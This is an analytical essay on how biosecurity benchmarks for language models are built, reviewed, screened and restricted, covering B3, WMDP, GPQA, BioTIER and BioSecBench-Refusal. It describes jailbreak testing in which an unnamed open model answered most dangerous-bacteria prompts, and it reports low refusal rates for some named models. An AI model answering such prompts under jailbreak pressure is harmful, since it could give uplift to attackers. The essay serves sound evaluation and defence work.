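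The filter shows that search did badly, but it doesn't measure how well a person would do with a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial with people, novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as the control group, so the earlier finding of no significant uplift is out of date. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a good answer to a B3 prompt may overstate what a novice would get from the same model.

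### The pilot on one model

Ackerman and colleagues tested B3 on an open-source model that performed comparably to leading commercial models on other benchmarks. They do not name the model, because it refused so few prompts that publicising the results might itself be an information hazard. They ran the prompts three times: once unchanged, once with jailbreaks, and once with jailbreaks and a random choice of three especially dangerous bacteria. They then evaluated the combined answers from both jailbroken runs.

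The model refused about 8% of the prompts, although the team had expected a safe model to refuse most of them even when jailbroken. The team discarded some irrelevant answers, including a few about Brussels sprouts, which the model had confused with a bacterium.

B3 tests models on notorious bacteria, which addresses another of the team's criticisms, that benchmarks tend to substitute less dangerous organisms. The amount and kind of public information may differ between a notorious bacterium and its substitute, so a model's skill with the substitute may be misleading. The team also considers it less risky to name the real organisms because B3 has no answer key.

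However, changing the bacterium weakens the test for uplift, because the team had tested each prompt with one particular bacterium. If the available information varies as much as the team says, a prompt that can't be answered with a search engine for one bacterium may be easy to answer that way for another. High ratings in the third run are therefore weaker evidence of uplift unless someone repeats the searches.

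Fifteen experts judged the answers. Some had PhD-level training in microbiology or a related science, while others specialised in biodefence or in the covert operations of states and terrorists. Each received roughly 200 to 400 answers and rated them on five dimensions:

- **Accuracy** (0 to 10): whether the answer was technically or operationally correct.
- **Completeness** (0 to 10): whether it had enough detail for someone to carry out the task.
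- **Novelty** (0 to 5): how far it went beyond existing knowledge.
- **Likelihood of acceptance** (0 to 100): whether a user would accept it instead of trying again or looking elsewhere.
- **Safety** (0 to 10): how hazardous it would be to make the answer public. Confusingly, a higher number means more danger.

The team took the median rating for each answer, dropped any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and recalculated the median. This changed the medians by less than 2%. But it treats disagreement as error, when two experts may disagree about how dangerous an answer is because one noticed something the other missed. The team does not report how often its experts agreed.

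It set two thresholds for concern, a rating of 6 or more for a "risk-averse" user and 8 or more for a "risk-tolerant" user.

| Measure | Average rating | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Safety (higher is more dangerous) | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model was usually accurate but often left out details needed to act on the answer. Its average novelty rating was only 1.62 out of 5. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the model poses relatively low biosecurity risk, and grade it B+ overall at the lower threshold and A- at the higher one.

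That conclusion relies on the kind of total they warn against in their example of 100 questions. If the 10% of answers that were accurate, complete and hazardous were spread thinly over the 117 tasks, they might not help an attacker much, but a cluster of them in one essential task could be serious. The pilot paper gives results for the nine categories but not for the 27 elements or the 117 tasks. It also does not separate essential tasks from optional ones or show results for attackers with different levels of skill.

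Even the categories differ more than the team suggests. On a combined risk score, the share of answers above the lower threshold was 5.3% for acquisition, 15.5% for delivery and execution, and 19.4% for target selection. The target selection figure seems to come from only about a dozen answers, so it could easily change in another test. But the first two are among the larger categories, and the threefold difference between them deserves an explanation, especially since the schema was meant to find such differences. The team says only that the model did not perform drastically differently across categories, and it recommends stronger safeguards for all of them.

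B3 is also slow to repeat because experts must read every answer. Liu and colleagues argue that biosecurity benchmarks should allow many tests in a short time, because new models appear quickly and manual scoring is slow. The B3 team accepts that its method is slower than multiple choice but says it needs far fewer resources than red-teaming. The team chose open-ended questions because multiple-choice scoring would not show how complete or hazardous an answer was.

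### Problems in the published figures

The pilot's printed formula for the combined risk score probably has a multiplication sign where it should have a plus. It multiplies five times the safety rating by half the product of accuracy and completeness. An answer with top ratings would score 2,500 before adjustments for novelty and likelihood of acceptance, yet the thresholds are 55 and 70, and the reported average is about 33. Adding the two parts instead gives a scale from 0 to 100, and the average ratings then produce a score of about 35.

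The number of answers is also uncertain. Ackerman and colleagues say that 942 were available for rating, but the percentages for the nine categories fit a total of 1,228. They also report that 124 answers, or 10.1%, were above the lower threshold for the combined score. That percentage fits a total of 1,228, whereas 124 of 942 would be 13.2%. The team may have rated more answers than it says, since a prompt that named a bacterium could appear once from each jailbroken run, or it may have counted some answers under more than one category.

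Another measure counts answers that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete. At the lower threshold, the overall figure is 47.6%, but the figures for individual categories range from 75.9% to 94.4%. These can't all be right, because an overall percentage can't be lower than the percentage in every category. The category figures seem to include answers that passed on accuracy alone. If so, the F grades that all nine categories received on this measure are far too harsh.

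The letter grades match the published conversion table only if the columns for the two thresholds are swapped. Swapping them makes sense, because a given percentage of answers should be more worrying at the higher threshold. As printed, the table would lower the model's risk-averse grade from B+ to about C. This matters because the team suggests that a developer could rerun B3 before each release and treat a grade of C or lower as a reason to hold the model back.

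## Having independent reviewers check the questions

A question based on a sound threat model can still have a wrong answer key, or wording that two experts read differently. Benchmark developers therefore ask other experts to check the questions before publication. Most developers disclose very little about how the review went, so readers often have to judge it from one or two sentences.

### What a reviewer can check

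Suppose a baker writes this question for an exam on breadmaking, with A as the correct answer:

Why does a loaf rise in the oven?

- A. The yeast produces carbon dioxide.
- B. Gas in the dough expands as it warms.
- C. The flour dissolves.
- D. The salt melts.

A reviewer could check five things:

- **Correct key.** Yeast keeps producing gas until the heat kills it, so A is true.
- **One defensible answer.** B is true as well. A model that chose B would lose a mark for a good answer.
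- **Clear wording.** The baker may have been thinking of dough rising on the worktop before baking. Asking about that would make A the best answer.
- **Suitable difficulty.** Anyone who owns a cookbook could probably answer, so the question can't tell a professional from an amateur.
- **Relevance to the threat model.** If the exam is meant to show whether a rival could copy the bakery's secret croissants, knowing why bread rises is weak evidence.

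Subject knowledge is enough for the first three checks, but a reviewer also has to see the threat model to judge relevance. Difficulty is hard to judge by reading a question, because someone who already knows the answer can't easily tell how long others would need to find it.

Reading a question also won't reveal every fault in its scoring. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong sorts bad questions into three groups: ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading problems. In the paper's example of a grading problem, the correct answer is "4" but the marking program rejects "4.00". A reviewer would notice this only by checking how the program marks real answers.

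*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a harmless benchmark about adapting laboratory protocols, shows how a developer can spell out the review criteria. At least two scientists reviewed each task, all with a relevant PhD and three or more years' experience. They rated the question's relevance and scientific soundness, the marking rubric's accuracy and depth of reasoning, and the overall quality. Tasks stayed in the benchmark only if the reviewers rated them "Very Strong" or "Excellent" on every criterion except depth of reasoning.

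Readers therefore know the standard a task had to meet. But Sivakumar and colleagues do not report how many tasks failed, and they give ratings only for the 149 tasks they kept. Those ratings were bound to be high because low-rated tasks had already been removed.

### GPQA: reviewers who had to answer

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has one of the best-documented review procedures. It is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and it does not test dangerous capabilities. Its reviewers had to answer each question before they could see the key:

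1. An expert wrote a question with four options and explained the answer.
2. Another expert in the same field answered it, then saw the key and gave feedback.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. A different expert in the field answered the revised version, again before seeing the key.
5. Three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with unrestricted web access.

GPQA's main set has 448 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA to test another method, experts answered 65% correctly. Non-experts answered 34% correctly after an average of more than 30 minutes per question, when guessing would have given 25%. This is good evidence that the answers were hard to look up. The check was also more demanding than the one for B3, whose developers tried each prompt in search tools themselves.

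The 65% is harder to interpret. It covers all the questions that the team collected, before it filtered out weak ones. When an expert's answer differs from the key, either the question is faulty or the expert is wrong. The GPQA team read the experts' comments and found that in about a quarter of these cases, the expert had acknowledged a mistake. A quarter of 35% is about nine percentage points, which raises the agreement between experts and key to 74%. (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes this adjustment as leaving out flawed questions, but it actually discounts the experts' own mistakes.)

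Up to about 26% of the questions might therefore have been faulty. The true share was probably lower, because some experts will have been wrong without realising it. But 26% is not a strict upper limit, because an expert can match a wrong answer key by luck or by sharing the writer's misconception.

To get a more reliable set, the team selected 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond. Both experts had to answer each question correctly, or one had to answer correctly while the other made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to answer wrongly. This rule removes many faulty questions, but it also removes good questions that only a few specialists can answer. Losing those would matter more in a dangerous-capability benchmark, because rare knowledge may be what an attacker lacks.

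Not every fault that a reviewer noticed was corrected. In a question on quantum computing, the second expert pointed out a wording error, but the only revision had already happened, so the error stayed.

GPQA is now mostly of historical interest as a test. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists a top score of 95.45% on its results page, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), as of 1 September 2026. It no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the benchmark is saturated. The score is also a rough check on the review, because a model would be unlikely to match the answer key on about 189 of 198 questions if many of the key's answers were wrong. The check is only rough because models may have seen the published answers during training.

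### What the dangerous-capability benchmarks report

Li and colleagues describe WMDP's check by at least two experts from different organisations in one sentence. They do not say what the experts looked for, whether the experts saw the answer key, how often they disagreed or how many questions they rejected. They describe a separate check for sensitive content, which the next section covers, in more detail.

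WMDP's questions were probably reviewed less thoroughly than GPQA's because there are so many of them. GPQA's experts took about 15 minutes per check and earned nearly $100 an hour. At that speed and pay, checking each of WMDP's 3,668 questions twice would have taken more than 1,800 hours and cost about $180,000, close to the roughly $200,000 reported for the whole benchmark. WMDP's experts probably worked faster, earned less or volunteered some of their time.

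Marshall and colleagues report that fifteen experts with PhDs, in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity, wrote all 542 BioTIER prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then checked the approved set for gaps, commissioned more prompts to fill them and put those through the same process.

A model should refuse 398 of the 542 prompts when they come from general users and answer the other 144. The 398 are divided into two tiers of risk. The prompts cover viruses, bacteria, toxins, prions, fungi and parasites, as well as methods not specific to any organism. The writers varied the length, tone, directness and framing so that a model could not succeed just by reacting to alarming words. Ten of the 24 themes in the answerable set are deliberately close to the boundary of what is risky.

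The check for gaps was partly automated. Two versions of Google's Gemini rated every approved prompt for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill it implied. The ratings showed that prompts a model should answer are generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than those it should refuse, a pattern that someone reading one prompt at a time could easily miss. Marshall and colleagues explain this mainly by the themes near the boundary, where they wanted general questions about risky subjects. Even so, a model could gain some marks by tending to refuse long, practical requests, whatever their subject.

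In BioTIER, the label on each prompt serves as the answer key, because it determines whether a refusal counts as right or wrong. Reviewers can check that a prompt makes biological sense, but deciding whether it is too dangerous to answer also requires a view about acceptable risk. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that some borderline cases may remain. They do not report how many prompts reviewers rejected or how often the reviewers initially disagreed. They also refer to "triple-consensus approval" without explaining whether three people had to agree or a prompt had to pass all three rounds.

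For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts wrote 107 tasks, which internal peer reviewers then checked for technical accuracy and suitability for inclusion. Wintermute and colleagues at least name their criteria, but "suitability" could mean difficulty, realism, relevance or all three. They don't report how many reviewers checked each task, how many rounds of review there were or how many tasks were rejected.

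The routine tasks and those that conceal a hazard need different checks. The routine tasks come from published research, and each has a reference to a paper in which it would have been relevant, so a reviewer can look up the paper to see whether the task is realistic. The tasks that conceal a hazard are fictional, and the hazard is in material such as an attached data file. A reviewer has to analyse that material to confirm that the hazard is there, because someone who read only the request might approve a task whose supposed hazard was harmless.

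In one version of the test, the model must also choose its reasons for refusing from a fixed list. It passes if it refuses and at least one of its reasons matches one that a human reviewer assigned. Wintermute and colleagues do not state whether anyone else checked the reviewer's reasons. If the reviewer overlooked a real risk, a model that refused and cited only that risk would fail.

The table below compares what the developers say their procedures checked. "Not stated" does not mean that nobody checked it.

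| Check | GPQA | WMDP | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | Yes, experts answered before seeing it | Not stated | Probably, through agreement on each prompt's risk | Yes, as part of technical accuracy |
| One defensible answer | Yes, two experts answered separately | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clear wording | Yes, with feedback and one revision | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
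| Suitable difficulty | Yes, non-experts tried with web access | Not stated | Language models rated the skill implied | Possibly, as part of suitability |
| Relevance to the threat model | No threat model | Not stated | Check for gaps across themes | Possibly, as part of suitability |

Model reports can be even vaguer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that experts developed and validated every question in a test about human pathogens, but doesn't describe the validation. To get full credit under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, a developer must state whether anyone checked the answer key or marking rubric and, where relevant, what happened to questions with ambiguous answers. Their invented example of good reporting takes only a few lines to say that two more experts checked the questions and that the developer discarded the five on which they disagreed. A developer using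 WMDP could also report that two experts checked the questions, but not what happened to disputed ones, because Li and colleagues didn't publish that.

### What "independent" can mean

At a minimum, an independent reviewer is someone who did not write the question. A fresh reader can catch slips that the writer no longer notices. Marshall and colleagues state that all BioTIER prompts had independent review, but their list of contributions shows that seven of the paper's nine authors wrote, reviewed, edited and approved prompts. They may never have approved their own prompts, but colleagues who take turns writing and approving will get to know each other's views about risk and may stop questioning assumptions they all share.

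A reviewer can also come from another organisation, which is the kind of independence WMDP reports. An outsider is less likely to have learned from the same sources as the question's writer or to worry about a colleague's deadline. But Li and colleagues require only that the two experts come from different organisations. They don't say whether either expert could be the writer's colleague, or even the writer. Both could also belong to the consortium that built the benchmark, so a different employer does not guarantee an outside view.

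GPQA's experts were also independent in that they answered the questions without knowing the key. A reviewer who sees the key first may look for reasons to accept it and miss that a plausible answer is wrong. None of the three dangerous-capability benchmarks reports this kind of check, although it would work for refusal tests too. A developer could remove the labels from a set of prompts, ask new experts to sort them into "refuse" and "answer", and count how often they matched the original labels.

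Finally, a reviewer can be independent in the sense of having no stake in the result. BioTIER ranks models from ten AI developers, and several unnamed AI firms helped pay for its development. Marshall and colleagues declare no conflict of interest and state that funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the manuscript. This is some reassurance against direct interference, but readers can't tell whether any of the ranked companies contributed. BioSecBench-Refusal comes largely from two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio. LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it has a commercial interest in models that don't refuse routine biology. This doesn't show that this interest influenced any task, but it is a reason to want outside reviewers.

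Even without such funding, benchmark developers have a stake in keeping questions, because every rejected question wastes money they have already spent and makes the finished set smaller. Payment can also encourage stricter checking. GPQA's team offered non-experts large bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to try hard and so reveal questions that were easier than their writers thought.

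Having reviewers answer without seeing the key is probably the most valuable of these for catching a wrong key. A colleague who has to work out the answer is more likely to notice an error than a stranger who reads the key and accepts it. Outside reviewers with no stake matter more for judging how dangerous a prompt is, because that judgment depends partly on values that colleagues may share.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

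If a developer does publish how often its reviewers agreed, the percentage can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 questions. The figures are invented:

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A accepts** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Reviewer A rejects** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 85 questions, but they would often agree by chance because both accept most questions. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the questions and both reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%, so they would agree on 78.12%.

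Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two reviewers achieved a little under a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. In the table, at least one reviewer rejected 20 of the questions, but both rejected only five of those. The review was supposed to identify bad questions, and although the reviewers agree that most questions are fine, they mostly disagree about which ones are bad.

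Kappa's drawback is that it depends on how common rejections are. If the reviewers had both accepted 43 questions and both rejected 42, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85%, but kappa would be about 0.70. A low value may therefore partly reflect a set with few bad questions. It is best to publish the four counts as well, so that readers can see how common rejections were.

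A high kappa also doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because two experts who learned the same mistake from the same textbook will agree on it.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report an agreement statistic such as kappa when people mark open-ended answers. They don't ask for one when experts review the questions, though the same reasoning applies. WMDP, BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal report no such statistic for their question reviews. GPQA's figures of 65% and 74% measure how often experts agreed with the answer key, which is slightly different from how often reviewers agreed with each other.

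### The case for and against consensus

Under a consensus rule such as BioTIER's, all reviewers must support every published question, so the finished set doesn't show how much they disagreed beforehand. In the invented example, the developer might drop the 15 disputed questions, rewrite them until both reviewers were satisfied, or keep them because one reviewer gave way. In all three cases, the developer could truthfully write that every question had consensus approval.

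It matters whether a reviewer gave way because of a good argument or because the other reviewer was more senior and everyone wanted to finish. Asking reviewers to write down their verdicts before any discussion would at least keep a record of the original disagreement.

McCaslin and colleagues, discussing how people mark answers, warn that settling disputes by majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent and that a single decision-maker can have too much influence. They add that persistent disagreement may come from a badly designed question, an unrepresentative group of experts or real uncertainty in the field. Dropping a badly designed question is sensible. But if experts really don't know whether a request is dangerous, dropping the question removes the kind of case on which developers most need guidance and makes the boundary between safe and dangerous requests look clearer than it is.

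The main argument for requiring consensus is that it gives each reviewer a veto. Often only one person on a panel knows enough about a narrow subject to spot a mistake, and a majority vote would overrule that person. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a flawed question, independently of the others. Requiring consensus would remove about 94% of the flawed questions, compared with about 65% for a majority vote.

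The veto rule also discards more good questions. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, the rule loses about 27%, compared with about 3% under majority voting. For a knowledge test, this loss is often acceptable, because experts can write more questions, while a wrong answer key penalises every model that answers correctly. The veto rule helps less if reviewers tend to miss the same errors or don't voice their doubts.

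A developer can apply a strict review rule and still publish the reviewers' disagreements. For *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents behave, three experts labeled each of 155 cases as accept, revise or exclude. All three chose the same label for 93 cases (60%). Expert A was stricter than Expert B, accepting 75.5% of the cases compared with 83.9%. The team then rechecked cases that had low scores or that the experts disagreed on.

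*SkillSafetyBench* also reports that at least two of the three experts agreed on every case. This 100% figure means little, and without the 60% figure it would give readers far too favourable an impression. With three labels, a case lacks a majority only if each expert picks a different one. Expert B never chose to exclude a case, so a three-way split required one of the other two to do so. If they rarely did, a majority was almost guaranteed.

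A developer can also decide in advance how much disagreement between reviewers calls for another opinion. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) applies such a rule to attack plans that people wrote during a trial, rather than to benchmark questions. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan separately. The researchers brought in a further expert if scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood. A similar rule for question reviews would stop a developer from deciding case by case which objections to take seriously.

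BioTIER's prompts are available only on request, for good reason, but publishing the number that failed in each round, or a count of first-round votes, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The need for secrecy therefore doesn't explain why developers leave out these kinds of figures.

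## Screening questions for sensitive content and limiting access

Reviewers who check a question for correctness want it to be accurate, clear and relevant to the threat model, but those same qualities can make it unsafe to publish. For example, a museum's exam for its night guards might include the question "Which door has a broken alarm?" The wording is clear, the answer is correct and every guard needs to know it, but it would be just as useful to a burglar.

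Mistakes in this check are also harder to undo than mistakes in an answer key. A developer can correct a wrong answer key after publication and rescore the models, but deleting a published hazardous question does not remove the copies other people have made.

Some hazards appear only when questions are read together, so a reviewer who judges them one at a time could approve them all. For example, a burglar would learn little from one question about when the guards change shifts, or from another about which corridor has no camera, but the two answers together might reveal a way in.

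### How WMDP's developers removed sensitive questions

Li and colleagues describe three steps:

1. They asked experts in each field to flag any question that seemed sensitive according to the expert's own view of the risks. They dropped every flagged question immediately.
2. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged whether each question in those subjects was sensitive.
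3. Outside lawyers helped them assess whether publication complied with US export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain military and dual-use goods and of technical information about them.

Dropping a question after a single flag is sensible, since losing a good question does far less harm than publishing a hazardous one. But Li and colleagues never define "sensitive information", which leaves each expert to apply a personal view of risk. Experts with different worries may then catch different dangers, though another panel could follow the same procedure and remove quite different questions.

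They also don't say what happened when the two extra experts disagreed. Suppose each expert would recognise 70% of the sensitive questions, independently of the other. The pair would catch 91% of them if one objection was enough to remove a question, but only 49% if both experts had to object.

Li and colleagues also do not say whether the extra experts had helped to write the benchmark, or how many chemistry and cybersecurity questions the screening removed. They give a figure only for biology: 122 questions removed, about one for every ten in the current public set. The missing chemistry figure matters because the writers deliberately collected chemistry questions near the boundary of what was sensitive. Cybersecurity questions make up more than half of the benchmark but did not get the second check.

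WMDP's developers had no agreed standard to follow. At a US National Academies workshop, one speaker called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes a researcher saying there is still no expert-backed guidance on which biological data poses meaningful risks. She was discussing training data, but people who screen benchmark questions face much the same problem.

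The legal assessment was the only one of the three steps that covered the publication as a whole, but it doesn't fill this gap, because a question can be legal to publish and still help an attacker. Li and colleagues defend some of the biology questions by saying that even people with little skill can easily find the information online. That is a good reason to worry less about each question, but it doesn't address what someone could learn from all of them together. In a risk questionnaire at the end of their paper, they acknowledge that WMDP might serve as a roadmap for misuse, and they rely on the screening to reduce this risk.

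Access to the papers behind the biology questions is more tightly restricted. SecureBio shares the collection only with people who give their name, affiliations and collaborators and promise not to pass it on. The papers come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the restriction mainly hides which ones were selected. Applicants are told on the request form to send an email if the collection hasn't arrived within 24 hours, which suggests that the vetting is fairly light.

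### Do the public questions track the removed ones?

Removing hazardous questions makes a benchmark safer but less direct, because the remaining questions may not measure the knowledge that matters. Li and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B scored about as well on the 122 biology questions removed from WMDP as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is evidence that WMDP still measures that knowledge. Their unlearning method trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity, while ordinary text has roughly the same effect as before.

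After unlearning, the model's accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing. The results on the public and private sets matched, which rules out some obvious failures. The public questions would have looked like poor proxies for the private ones if the model had known only the public material, or if unlearning had removed only that material.

The evidence is still thin because it rests on only two comparisons between the sets. With 122 private questions, each private score has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points, so the scores could look similar even if there is a moderate difference.

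A more serious problem is that an ordinary virology exam might have passed the same check. Unlearning also pushed Zephyr-7B's score on a general virology test close to chance, so that score fell along with the private score even though nobody designed the general test to track hazardous knowledge. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that WMDP is a better proxy than a university exam. Showing that it is would require testing many models and finding that their WMDP scores predict their private scores better than their exam scores do.

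The 122 private questions may also be less hazardous than their removal suggests. The writers were trying to produce questions that were safe to publish, so these were probably only slightly too hazardous to release. An expert trying to test the most dangerous knowledge would have written different questions, and scores on the public set might track scores on those less closely.

Li and colleagues said when they announced the benchmark that unlearning had removed the model's knowledge of both sets. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of risks and safeguards, objects that lower WMDP scores are only a proxy and do not show that the knowledge was removed completely or robustly. The review is right, since further training restored an unlearned model's cybersecurity score.

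The result also casts doubt on how much the screening protected. A small, publicly downloadable model correctly answered well over half of the removed questions, so much of the information was probably already in public text. Withholding the questions may still have been worthwhile, because choosing among four options is easier than knowing what to ask, and an attacker could learn from a list of expert questions which facts matter. The Frontier Model Forum calls this second problem an attention hazard.

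### Limiting who sees the rest

Developers can also keep sensitive material in a benchmark and restrict who sees it. The Forum's three tiers, which cover evaluations of biological risk in general, give a rough idea of what could go where:

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone | General methods, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations, and harmless or redacted example questions |
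| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results |
| Only those who need it to deal with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets |

B3 fits this scheme fairly well. Ackerman and colleagues published its nine categories and 27 elements, which they consider too general to reveal anything beyond the existing literature. They restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could guide an attack step by step. This restriction addresses the danger that harmless-looking entries pose in combination, which WMDP's question-by-question screening could miss.

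Because access is restricted, outsiders can criticise the categories but not most of the tasks. A missing task is probably harder to notice than a missing category, so the restricted tasks most need fresh readers. Ackerman and colleagues don't explain in their note on the restriction who will vet users or what standard applicants must meet.

BioTIER limits access in two different ways. Its risk tiers set out who should get an answer from a model:

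| Tier | Prompts | Subject matter | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

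Marshall and colleagues also recommend that developers remove first-tier topics from training data. A separate tag marks prompts about organisms and toxins on government control lists so developers can restrict them further, even for verified scientists.

The middle tier is the most useful part of this design. With only two categories, a developer has to either deny a virologist ordinary professional help or offer it to everyone. But the tier works only if the developer can identify the virologist. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that people may share or fake credentials, that institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff, and that confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions.

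SecureBio also limits access to the benchmark itself. It offers BioTIER to AI developers for testing models before release, and considers requests for the data from organisations with a track record in AI safety research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that developers outside SecureBio do use the benchmark. But SecureBio decides who can examine its own test closely, and requiring a track record favours established groups over newcomers who may be more sceptical.

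Test results can be sensitive as well. Marshall and colleagues name every model they tested, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused only 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused. But they conceal the subject of one theme in the most dangerous tier, because most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. The B3 team instead published results by category and withheld the model's name.

The Forum's guidelines allow evaluators to name a weak model if it is already public, partly because outside experts can then help fix it. This reasoning makes sense for a model people use through a company's service, but it is less convincing for DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, because nobody can add safeguards to existing copies. Marshall and colleagues would probably reply that an attacker could find a permissive model by trying a few, and that public comparisons give developers a reason to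 improve.

### Attestation and partial publication

Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a developer can omit sensitive details from a model report without losing credit, as long as an independent party has seen those details and supplies an attestation, a statement about what it has seen. The omitted details can concern hazardous biology or methods of getting around a model's safeguards.

An outsider's attestation is better than asking readers to trust the developer, but its value depends on what the outsider attests to. Confirming that they received the questions is much weaker than confirming that they read them and that the questions test what the developer says they test. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a statement relevant to the missing information but don't require it to include a judgement of quality. Their standard covers only how clearly a developer reports a test, so a bad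 test can meet it.

Developers can often also show readers an example. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one example question and answer, with hazardous parts blacked out if necessary. Their invented example omits the organism and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see that the model had to write a long protocol.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included an example question. Reed and colleagues accepted attestations in place of sensitive details, so apparently none of the reports offered an attestation in place of the examples either. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the result reflects earlier practice rather than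 a failed attempt to comply.

One test in the Claude report was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or making plans, or how detailed an answer had to be. A single redacted example would have made this much clearer.

Developers can also redact the benchmark data they release. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal hazardous biomedical details under pressure, allows sensitive prompts and responses to be redacted. Its public records keep the identifiers and the labels describing how each model responded, so outsiders can recompute the scores and margins of error. They can't check whether a label is right when the response is redacted.

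*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions but disguising the answers. Experts would run each answer through a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters that is practically impossible to convert back into the original text. Someone testing a model would hash its answer and check whether the two strings match.

The proposal includes a blind check of the answer key, as GPQA's review did. Other experts answer each question and hash their answers. The organiser, who never sees the answers themselves, keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match.

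The method works for only a narrow range of questions. Even a small difference in wording produces a completely different hash, so each answer must be short and have one standard form. This rules out open-ended prompts like those in B3. Multiple-choice questions are also unsuitable, because an attacker could hash all four options and see which one matches.

Hashing doesn't entirely protect a short answer. Bricman suggests using a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. An attacker with a list of 1,000 plausible answers could still try them all on one core in about 17 hours, and could use a language model to put the most likely ones first. The questions also remain public, and a question can reveal sensitive information even without its answer. For example, "Which door has a broken alarm?" reveals that one of the doors has a broken alarm.

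### The dispute over openness

A National Academies account describes a controversy in the early 2010s over publishing research on how bird flu could spread between mammals. Critics feared that publication would give attackers a blueprint, while the biosecurity scholar Gronvall stresses in the same account that science advances by sharing findings. Benchmark developers face a similar choice about whether to publish their questions, which also lose value if models have seen the answers.

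One argument for openness is that anyone can rerun a public benchmark such as WMDP on a model and check the developer's score, whereas readers have to take a private result on trust. To show why trust may not be enough, McCaslin and colleagues cite companies in other industries that misled the public about safety, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests. Bricman adds that compulsory private testing could erode trust.

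Defenders of secrecy can reply that an outside tester with confidential access could rerun a private test without publishing it. This is a good answer if the tester has enough time, is free to publish disagreements and doesn't depend on the developer for future work. An attestation that only confirms receipt of some documents doesn't show that anyone reran the test.

Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers can spot the problems in B3's risk formula and grading table only because the team published them. When access is restricted, approved users can still find faults. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a bug that affected three expert-written biology tests. The instructions contained a stray dollar sign, and when a model copied it, the marking software treated a clear answer as missing. But a company running a test before a product launch is more likely to notice that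 kind of bug than to question whether the threat model makes sense.

A third argument is that researchers need shared measures, which was one of the reasons for creating WMDP. Restricted benchmarks can meet much of this need. For example, Marshall and colleagues compared 52 models from ten developers on the same prompts without publishing the full set. But a student or small laboratory with a new idea for a safeguard may not qualify for access.

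The main argument for keeping questions secret is that publishing them could spread dangerous information. The usual reply is that proxy questions leave out the most hazardous material and that the rest is already public. This reply is fairly persuasive for a single WMDP question but much weaker for something like B3's task list, where the danger comes from which tasks are listed and in what order.

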